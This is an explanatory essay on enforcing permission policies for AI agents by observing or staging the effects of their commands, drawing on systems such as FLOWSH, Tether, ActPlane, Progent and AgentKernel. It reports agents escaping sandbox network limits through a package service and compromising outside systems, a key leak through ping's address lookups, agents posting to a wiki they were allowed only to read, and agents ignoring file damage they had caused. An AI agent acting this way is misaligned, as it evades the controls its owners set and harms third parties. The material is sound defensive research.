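The Model Context Protocol's post distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint can be useful even if some servers get it wrong, for example by helping a user choose between tools. If safety depends on a tool's declaration being true, the post recommends enforcing it by other means, such as a sandbox or network controls. On the user's own machine, a sandbox can stop a tool from connecting to the internet whatever its developer declared. When the tool runs on another company's server, the user can limit what the agent sends there, but not what the company does with it.

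## Judging a command by the changes it makes

If a harness can't trust a tool's declaration or predict a command's effects from its text, it can run the command and look at what changed, but by then the command may already have done damage. Several research systems therefore run the command under observation, hold back as many of its changes as they can, and apply a policy to those changes before they become permanent. In effect, they compute T(s, c) on a copy instead of predicting it.

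*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that judged a command by its text instead of its effect. The agents were not a reliable second check, since in 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### Holding changes in a separate layer

Linux includes a file system called OverlayFS, which puts an empty writable layer on top of existing files. A command run on top of it can read the real files, but when it changes one, the new version goes into the layer, and when it deletes one, a marker goes there instead. The harness can then list what changed and either copy the changes to the real disk or throw the layer away. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues apply this kind of isolation to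 software components whose workings the user can't see.

When a prompt shows a command such as "python3 setup.py", staging lets the user or a policy judge a list of changed files instead of the command. In the third state of the settings example, the list would include the common settings file, whichever path the agent had used.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, which uses its own file system to hold a whole session's changes until the user reviews them. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. In one of these, a script copied the source folder to a staging site and then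 deleted the original. The user could still reject the changes during review. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion would be easier to miss in a large one.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, it asked the user 0.4 questions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Both completed at least 98% of the tasks. Each question is about a path, so one answer covers every command that touches that path. YoloFS asks before the agent reads a private file, because a snapshot can't undo the read.

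*NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that uses a language model, points out that other programs can't see staged changes. A running web server, for example, won't pick up new settings while they are staged. *NaSh* proposes an "inverse overlay", which changes the real files immediately and keeps the old versions so that the harness can restore them. The server can then read the new settings at once, but it may act on bad ones before anyone rejects them.

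Staged changes also need a version check. If a colleague edits settings.json while the agent's version is waiting, accepting the agent's version could erase the colleague's edit.

### Labels that follow the data

A list of changed files doesn't show whether a file contains private information. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with three commands:

1. The agent uploads report.txt, a harmless status report, to a website.
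2. It copies a confidential list of servers into report.txt.
3. It repeats the first command exactly.

The first upload is acceptable and the second isn't, so a call-based policy must get one of them wrong. Tether allows the first and refuses the second because it keeps a label on each file. The copy in step 2 changes the label of report.txt from public to sensitive, and the policy forbids uploading sensitive files.

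This technique, information-flow control, attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs use the data. A copy of a private file therefore gets the same label as the original, even though it has a different inode number.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to a complete shell for agents. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Trust matters because untrusted text may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

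When a command uses several pieces of data, FLOWSH combines their labels with an operation called join, written ⊔. The result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. The label of a command c is

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(f₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(fₘ) ⊔ ℓ(e₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(eₙ).

Here the context is what the model has seen so far, f₁ to fₘ are the files the command accesses, and e₁ to eₙ are the network addresses it contacts. The label for arguments applies only when the harness fills in stored text that the main model hasn't seen.

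Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that compares the shop's prices with a supplier's quote. The developer, Ana and Ben may read the prices, which are trusted. The developer, Ben and Carla may read the quote, which is untrusted because it came from outside. If everything else the command uses is trusted and public, then

trust: trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

readers: {developer, Ana, Ben} ∩ {developer, Ben, Carla} = {developer, Ben}.

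The comparison is therefore untrusted, and only the developer and Ben may read it.

### One command through FLOWSH

After opening both files, the script asks a public website for the day's exchange rate and then writes comparison.txt in the project folder. With the policy that Kim and colleagues used in their tests, FLOWSH would handle it like this:

| What the script does | What FLOWSH does | Label of the command |
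|---|---|---|
| Starts | Takes the label of the agent's context | Trusted; anyone may read |
| Opens the prices | Joins the file's label | Trusted; developer, Ana, Ben |
| Opens the quote | Joins the file's label | Untrusted; developer, Ben |
| Requests the exchange rate | Blocks the request | Untrusted; developer, Ben |
| Writes comparison.txt | Stages the file, then accepts it when the script ends | Untrusted; developer, Ben |

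The script runs in a sandbox whose only connections to the rest of the machine are its files and a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. FLOWSH uses eBPF to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. These record the inode number of each file opened by the script or any program it starts, so FLOWSH can identify a file even when it is opened through a link. If the monitor loses a record, FLOWSH treats the command as if it may have read anything and gives it the most restrictive label.

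The proxy checks each request before it leaves. The test policy lets a request through if everything that influenced it is trusted, or if the recipient may read all the data involved. Neither is true here, so the proxy returns an error and the script continues without the exchange rate. If the script had requested the rate before opening the quote, the request would have gone through, because its label was still trusted at that point.

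This policy lets trusted but confidential data leave the machine. It guards against attackers who plant instructions in untrusted text, but it doesn't stop a model from disclosing a secret through its own mistake. Kim and colleagues note that an owner can remove the exception for trusted data, but that this leads to more questions and fewer tasks finished without help.

FLOWSH holds file changes until the command ends. The policy allows an untrusted command to write in the project and temporary folders, except to protected files such as git hooks. FLOWSH therefore accepts comparison.txt without asking for approval and stores its label with the inode. A command that reads the file next week in a new session will inherit the same restrictions. Git runs hooks after the command that wrote them has ended, so protecting them also covers some delayed effects.

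If the script had also changed a hook, FLOWSH would have asked the user about the command's changes and listed the files that broke the policy.

Observing a change doesn't show whether the owner wants it. If the agent had seen only trusted data, this test policy would let it write to the common settings file from the shop's folder without asking. An owner who wants to keep the projects apart would need another rule.

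### Why a request can't wait like a file

The harness can discard a staged file because it is still on the owner's machine, but nobody can take back a request once a server has received it. FLOWSH treats every request as a possible disclosure, including those that only fetch a page, because the address can carry data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents posted to a public wiki although they were allowed only to read the web.

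When FLOWSH blocks a request, it reports the destination after the command ends instead of pausing the command to ask the user. The report includes an identifier that the agent can pass along when it runs a command that needs the connection. FLOWSH then asks the user before starting that command. An approval covers data with that label going to that destination, for that command only.

*Cordon* holds back outgoing messages for longer, keeping them in an outbox until it has checked the whole task, while local changes wait in a separate copy. In its example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message. The message may no longer contain the exact key, but Cordon has recorded that the message derives from the log, so it can stop it from being sent. The approach suits messages that need no answer, but an agent that needs the exchange rate for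 its next step can't leave the request in an outbox until the task is over.

Staging therefore can't make a command with both kinds of effect fully reversible. If a script announces a new release on a website and then changes files, the announcement may pass the check and go out. It will remain on the website even if the user later rejects the file changes.

### How many questions FLOWSH saves

Kim and colleagues ran the model GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office and programming tasks, such as planning a week around a calendar, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public test for agents. They compared FLOWSH with three sandboxes and with a simpler use of labels:

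| Protection | Knowledge tasks completed | Questions per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Questions per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox, with no file writes | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
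| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The lax sandbox completed the most tasks. FLOWSH's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on knowledge tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench, but it asked 5.8 and 22.5 times fewer questions per completed task, respectively.

The size of this reduction depends on the comparison. The lax and standard sandboxes can't guarantee that a shell command is safe, so the researchers had them prompt the user before every one, even if it only reads. A real harness with a list of allowed commands, or with a classifier that answers in the user's place, would prompt the user less often but wouldn't provide FLOWSH's guarantee. The researchers also set the files' labels for each task in advance. A user would have to set them or accept the default, which treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and private.

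Label tracking did not cause all of FLOWSH's 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. Of these, 44 were on tasks that the lax sandbox also failed every time. Another 21 needed a program to keep running in the background, such as a web server, and FLOWSH stops every program when the command that started it ends.

The other test used 19 cases in which a web page, email or similar source contained malicious instructions. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as the instructions reach it. The instructions reached the model in 45 of FLOWSH's runs. In 39 of these, FLOWSH's first question to the user was about the attack, so no earlier prompts had worn down the user's attention. On average, FLOWSH asked 1.2 questions before the attack was over, compared with 4.1 for the lax sandbox.

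In these tests, an ideal approver answered all the questions and refused every action the attacker had influenced. Real users approve nearly everything, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether FLOWSH's prompts would lead to better decisions.

They also tested what happens when nobody is available to answer:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
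|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels on the agent only | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

FLOWSH completed the most tasks of the three that stopped every attack, but its success on knowledge tasks depended heavily on the data involved. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted data with private data. Comparing a supplier's quote with confidential prices is that last kind of task, so an agent in the shop's position would often need someone to answer.

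Each shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second in FLOWSH, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the model had extra instructions to read.

### The costs of caution

FLOWSH can see which files a command opened but not what the command did with them. To avoid missing a disclosure, it assumes that everything the command took in may have influenced everything it produced. Labels can therefore spread further than the data:

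- A file counts as read in full if a program opens it for reading, even if the program reads nothing.
- The command's final label applies to all the files it changed. If a script writes a public page and only then opens a private file, the page becomes private too.
- Everything from one web address has the same label, although a site such as GitHub holds material from many authors.
- Changing an existing file can only add restrictions, so the file stays private even after a command removes the private text.

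Measurements of Tether, which makes similar assumptions, show how this can interrupt ordinary work. Sistla and colleagues replayed 1,590 recorded runs in which agents did nothing wrong, and Tether flagged 74 of them (4.7%). In 17 of the 74, the agent had run a text search over a large part of the disk. The search program opened every file there, including secret ones, so Tether treated the agent as having seen the secrets and blocked what it did next. In another 50, the agent edited protected system files, often while installing software. The 4.7% covers only runs whose actions Tether can fully trace, which excludes those with background programs or databases.

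Tether reduces the spread of labels by distinguishing a copy from a read. If a command copies a private file without printing it, the new file becomes private but the agent's own context does not, so the agent can still send public information elsewhere. Finer tracking would have to follow data inside each program. Kim and colleagues point out that this takes separate work for each programming language and can slow programs down.

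Accepting or rejecting a command's changes as a whole also means that the user can't keep nine harmless changes and reject a tenth that breaks the policy. Kim and colleagues chose this design because accepting only some of the changes can leave files inconsistent with each other. For example, a command might rename a file and update its name in a protected settings file. If the user could accept only the renaming, the settings would point to a file that no longer exists. A user who wants only some of the changes has to reject them all and ask the agent for a narrower command, which the agent may not get right.

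The observer can also miss things. Tether's policies are written in Lean, and its developers proved, for instance, that under their test policy, secret data never reaches the agent's context if the agent starts without any. The proofs apply to a simplified list of actions, such as "copy" and "upload", which another part of Tether derives from system calls. Through testing, the developers found and fixed a mistake in an early version of that part, which didn't follow hard links. No proof about the policy could have revealed this mistake. Tether also blocks some faster ways of moving data that its monitor can't observe, and FLOWSH supports TCP but not UDP, the other main kind of network traffic.

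### Rules on operating-system events

An owner may also care about the order of events, as with a rule that tests must pass before the agent records a change in git. FLOWSH's labels don't express that. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe an enforcement engine that can, using rules about events in the operating system. For the shop, such a rule might look like this in ActPlane's notation:

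```text
rule tests-first:
  block exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test before committing."
```

The engine runs in the Linux kernel and records when a program changes a file in src and when a test run succeeds. It allows the agent to run "git commit" only if a test run has succeeded since the latest change. The rule applies to every program that a tool call starts, so it also covers a commit inside a script called release.sh. A filter on the call's text would miss that commit because the text contains only the script's name.

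ActPlane also uses labels. A program that reads a file of passwords gets the file's label and passes it on to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then stop any program with that label from connecting to an outside address.

A rule can "block" an operation before it happens, "kill" the program just afterwards, or only "notify" the agent. The engine evaluates one event at a time and doesn't stage changes, so if it stops a script at the fifth step, the script has already carried out the first four.

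Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from their survey of instruction files in software projects. For each rule, a model wrote two sequences of actions that complied and three that broke it. One of the three broke the rule directly, another did so through a script, and the last hid the violation behind an innocent-looking command. A response to a violation counted as correct only if the system intervened and the agent then tried to comply:

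| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Permitted sequences handled correctly, of 76 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Patterns on the text of calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Labels on tool calls (FIDES) | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The three systems that inspect only tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. Most of ActPlane's advantage therefore comes from monitoring what happens after the call starts.

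Explaining violations mattered about as much as detecting them. The engine detected about three quarters of violations with or without explanations. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when the engine's feedback included the broken rule and how to comply, compared with 31.4% after a bare refusal. The explanations also seem to have caused more mistakes, since ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 permitted sequences when it gave them and with only one when it didn't. Most of these mistakes came from rules that were too broad.

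A language model had translated the rules from ordinary English, and some were too narrow. The model revised the rules after seeing the 28 violations they had missed, and ActPlane then handled 26 of those cases. Since the model had already seen these cases, the result doesn't show how well the new rules would work on others.

In a separate test, agents received 361 workplace tasks that called for something unsafe, such as wiping a system's settings. Without ActPlane, 106 ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it. The model that wrote the rules had read the task descriptions, which often named the file or command involved, so it had more advance information than an owner usually would. The harms ActPlane missed were offensive messages, unsafe text inside files, and changes made within other services,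 such as a database.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's recorded actions and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel, which starts far more programs. With 100 rules, the increase was at most 8.4%. No rule took effect during these measurements, so the increases reflect only the time spent monitoring.

ActPlane observes real events, but a rule such as tests-first still identifies an action by a program's name. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that names git would not cover an agent using a custom git client, even if the result were the same. The engine would still detect the client writing files and opening connections, so an owner could protect the project's history with a rule about the files where git stores it. That rule would apply to any client, but it would also stop harmless git commands that write to the same files,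 unless the owner found a way to distinguish them from harmful ones.

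## Should policies be written over effects?

An owner who wants to protect a project's history can write a rule about git or about the files where git stores that history, and much the same choice comes up for any permission. The case for effect-based policies has four premises:

1. Owners mostly care about what an agent changes or discloses, not about how it words its requests.
2. The same call can have different effects in different states.
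3. A call-based policy gives the same answer in all of those states, so it permits too much in some or forbids too much in others.
4. A harness can identify an effect in time to stop it.

If all four are true, owners should write their policies over effects. This could mean that an owner states a rule in terms of effects, such as "don't change the blog", and the harness enforces it by checking calls. An owner can have good reasons to state a rule this way whatever the software can do. It could also mean that the harness checks the effects themselves, which is possible only if it can identify them in time.

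### What developers ask of agents

Many software projects have instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which developers describe how agents should work. For their research on ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues collected these files from 64 popular projects and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning they require, forbid or set conditions on something an agent does. Language models labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

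| What a checker would have to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event, such as a command or a file access | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| A sequence of events or a flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

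These classes describe what a checker would need to look at, which is only indirect evidence of what developers care about. The rule against pushing to main presumably protects the main version of the code, but another rule about a single command might exist only so that everyone works the same way.

The 38% on file contents support the premise best, because they concern the finished text, however the agent produced it. In JavaScript, const and let are two ways to declare a variable. A checker can find a stray "let" in the arguments of a write_file call, but if the agent generates the file with a script, the text may appear only in the result.

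The 17% on reasoning and style fit less well. An explanation counts as an effect because the agent discloses it, but comparing the state before and after can't establish whether the message really explains the agent's reasoning.

All 64 are software projects, so the figures may not apply to agents that handle email or payments. Developers may also keep their strictest rules in permission settings instead of instruction files.

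Zheng and colleagues also examined what a checker would have to know to apply each policy. Of the 1,127 policies that a system could observe, 73.6% need context that the policy doesn't contain. Of these 1,127, 64.2% need context about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% need context about the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Among policies about sequences of events, 95% need project or task context.

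Enforcing a policy such as "never modify upstream source code" requires someone to identify the upstream files, whether the rule is written over calls or effects. Whoever writes the rule has to know which paths to list in a call-based version, or which files count as upstream in an effect-based one. Writing it over effects does spare the owner from listing every command that could change those files.

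### Rules about procedure

The rule about running tests before committing looks like a counterexample to the claim that owners care about effects. Two commits can leave the project's files identical, yet the rule permits only the one that followed a test run.

A defender of effect-based policies can answer that the state s may include a record of the latest successful test and any edits since. The policy E(s, T(s, c)) can then return different results for the two commits. This works formally, but it stretches the idea of an effect-based policy, because the rule now concerns what happened before the commit rather than what the commit changes.

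A better answer is that the developer wants working code and uses the test run as evidence of it. A harness could get that evidence more directly by running the tests itself on a staged copy of the commit, so it wouldn't matter whether the agent had run them earlier.

Some rules require a procedure for its own sake, not as a substitute for a result. "Do not update dependencies without approval" may exist to protect someone's right to decide, and an unapproved update breaks the rule even if it turns out well. Commit-time authorization handles such rules by making a valid approval one of the conditions for the change. The premise therefore holds for most rules, but a usable policy language must also be able to refer to history and approvals.

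### What call-based policies do well

The settings file and Tether's repeated upload leave little doubt that one call can have different effects. How much this matters depends on the tool. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, contrast send_money, whose arguments name the recipient and the amount, with run_python, whose argument can be any program. A rule on the arguments covers most of what an owner cares about with send_money, but for run_python it would have to analyse the program.

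For narrow tools, call-based policies have advantages. People can read them, a harness can apply them before anything runs, and software can compare two of them exactly. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to control how an agent's permissions grow.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, and it allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted on Slack, so the agent needs more tools. The language model proposes a new policy, and a solver (a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold) compares it with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P permits. If

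A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy P′ permits nothing that P didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Suppose one of the recent messages contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if these fool the language model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver will detect that the policy has grown, and an approver can refuse.

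The guarantee covers which calls an agent can make, but not their effects. For instance, an agent that edits the build file can add to what a permitted "make test" does without changing the set of permitted calls.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver in this test accepted every request for more permissions. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

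A list of permitted calls written in advance can't fully cover a request such as "refund the person who sent me money last week", because nobody has looked up the recipient yet. Sapien's policies therefore describe permitted sequences of calls. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who paid the user last week, and only the amount that person sent. A language model writes the policy before the agent reads any outside material. If the user delegates part of the task to a document, such as an online to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the document.

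Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87% on AgentDojo and 23% to 35% on Toolathlon.

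These tests suit call-based policies because they limit general-purpose tools. AgentDojo has none, and on Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues blocked the tool for running Python locally and required Sapien's policies to restrict terminal commands. The results are good evidence that call-based policies work for agents with narrow tools, but they don't show how well such policies would work for a coding agent with an open shell.

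The argument against call-based policies applies only partly to both systems, because their decisions depend on more than the call. Each decision has the form P(h, c), where h is the history of the task so far, including the results of earlier calls. Those results contain part of the state, such as last week's payments. The argument still applies to any two states that have produced the same history. For example, if the agent has never inspected config/settings.json, nothing in h shows whether it is an ordinary file or a link, so P(h, c) is the same in both cases.

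### What a monitor can stop

Rice's theorem rules out a predictor that is right about every program, but a harness can sometimes avoid prediction by watching a program run and halting it just before a forbidden step. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies this method can enforce.

Let σ be a run of a program, which is a sequence of steps, and let ok(σ) mean that the run complies with the policy. A monitor that only watches and halts can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

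1. The policy judges each run on its own, without reference to what the program might have done in other runs.
2. If the beginning of a run already breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it. For every beginning τ and continuation σ, if ok(τ) is false, then ok(τσ) is false too.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The second condition is needed because the monitor has no information about the program's future steps. If it allowed a violation that later steps could correct, the program might stop before taking them. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, which roughly means that they forbid some identifiable bad event.

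Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether a read has happened. It allows everything until the first read, and after that it halts the program if it tries to send a message.

The policy that every customer who pays must receive the service is outside the class. However long the customer has waited, the program could still deliver, so the monitor can never be sure of a violation. Halting the program would only guarantee that the service never arrives. The monitor can enforce a weaker policy, that the program may do nothing except deliver after a payment, but the program could comply by doing nothing after taking the payment.

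Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this result to agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate that checks each call before it runs can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user revokes its access. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation was ready could enforce this rule.

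Staging lets a harness delay changes to files, and an outbox lets it delay some messages. Whether a harness can enforce an effect-based policy therefore depends partly on how long it can delay the effect.

A harness may also observe events it can't prevent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate the actions a monitor controls from those it can only observe. Their first example forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the policy because it controls the logins. Their other example requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. This is a safety property, since a missed deadline is an identifiable bad event, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states similar limits for AI safeguards, which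 can block only events the system controls and can base decisions only on what they observe.

The supplier who sold the goods after reading a cancellation is one such case, because the harness controls the message but not the sale. So the fourth premise is true only of effects that the harness can identify no later than the last step it controls.

Rules against disclosure fail Schneider's first condition, because whether one piece of data has influenced another depends partly on what the program would have produced from different data. A monitor can still prevent the disclosure by enforcing a stricter rule, as FLOWSH does, but the stricter rule also stops some harmless commands.

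### The semantic gap

Schneider adds that the rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program could send one, including obscure ways. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident involving one such obscure way. Claude Code used to run ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds, without asking the user. An agent misled by text in a code file could use ping to leak secret keys, because ping first looks up the other computer's address, and that lookup can carry data to an outside server.

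A rule on the command's name missed this leak, which would also be hard to catch with a rule on network events, because nearly every program that uses the internet looks up addresses. A monitor can reliably record each lookup without being able to tell an ordinary one from a leak.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this difficulty the semantic gap. People express a policy at one level of abstraction, but software has to enforce it at another. Conventional systems handle different kinds of decisions in different layers. An operating system controls which files a browser may write, while the browser, which keeps track of websites, controls which cookies each site receives. An agent turns a request in ordinary language into tool calls and commands with no such layers in between.

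Policy writers therefore face a trade-off. A program can't easily hide low-level events, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, from the kernel, but these events reveal little about what the agent is trying to do. A call such as send_email, with a recipient and a text, reveals much more about the agent's purpose, but a call to a general tool doesn't limit what the program behind it then does.

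Even low-level events are not fully reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards switched off, escaped restrictions on their network access through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The sandboxes limited the agents' direct connections but allowed connections to the package service, which could make other requests on the agents' behalf. A monitor that covered only each sandbox's own connections would have recorded connections to a permitted service.

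For other harms, neither level is enough. In one of Sapien's tests, the user wants a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. The agent writes to the correct file whether it follows the user or the attacker. A rule on calls or on which files change would permit both writes, because the harm lies in what the directions mean. Cases that depended on meaning made up more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out. An owner could write an effect-based policy against dangerous directions, but a person or a fallible model would have to apply it.

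### Combining the layers

Since each kind of check depends on different information, some designs use several. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a security layer between agents and the operating system, which checks actions at four points:

| Check | When it happens | What it can know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the call | Before the call runs | The tool, its arguments and its declared permissions | What a script does or where a link leads |
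| A language model's judgement of intent | Before doubtful or high-impact calls | The user's goal and the proposed action | What the program will actually do |
| A list of allowed files and addresses, enforced in the kernel | While the tool runs | What the tool and every program it starts try to reach | Why they do so, and what happens inside remote services |
| A comparison of the plan with the record | Afterwards | What the agent planned or claimed, and which calls ran | Anything missing from the record |

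Suppose the user asks for a dark theme in the shop, the agent runs a script to set it, and config/settings.json is a symbolic link to the common settings, which are outside /work/shop. The rules on the call might allow the script by name, and a language model would probably classify it as fitting the request. If the kernel allows writes only to files in /work/shop and resolves symbolic links before checking the path, it would block the write. If config/settings.json were a hard link instead, a list of paths would allow the write, and the later comparison might miss it too, because the record would show a write to the expected path.

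The kernel's list also exposes omissions in a tool's declaration. In AgentKernel, a tool whose declaration leaves out an effect runs into the kernel's limits, which leads to a refusal. But a declaration that is too broad can still allow more than the task needs.

When several parties set limits, AgentKernel permits only what all of them allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx.

Here S_dev is the most the developer allows the agent to do, S_ops is what the operator permits, S_ctx is what the current situation permits, and S_eff is the result. No party can widen the permissions alone. But if three independent checks each wrongly stop 2% of harmless actions, together they wrongly stop about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). Zou and colleagues support their design with a security analysis, not with measurements of how often it stops harmful or harmless actions.

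Ray's results help explain what an extra check can contribute. Suppose an owner accepts that a gate will miss a share β of violations. Let F(I, β) be the smallest share of harmless actions that any gate using information I must then block. If I′ contains everything in I and something more, then

F(I′, β) ≤ F(I, β).

Giving a gate the destination of a link, for example, can't make the best possible gate worse, but it may not improve it, and a real gate may use the information badly. Blocking an action whenever any check fails is simple, but it isn't necessarily the best way to combine the information from the checks. The inequality also applies only to a single decision that doesn't affect what the agent does next. Agents often try something else after a refusal, so Ray warns that tests on recordings made without a gate may not predict how well the gate works in use.

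A mixed design also lets an owner state a rule over effects and enforce it by restricting calls where that is good enough. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any looser policy that follows from it. For example, a rule that lets the agent change files only through a tool that only creates new files in the shop's folder and refuses links guarantees that the agent won't change the blog's existing settings. This stricter rule blocks little useful work if the task is to add new pages. For a coding agent that needs a shell, an equally safe rule on the text of calls would forbid nearly everything useful, so the harness has to observe or stage what the commands do.

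Somebody still has to check that the enforced rules match what the owner meant. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the natural standard is that the original wording and the formal policy should permit the same actions in every state the system can reach. No program can test this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. An owner who writes "don't share sensitive data" has named an effect but hasn't specified which data is sensitive or who may receive it.
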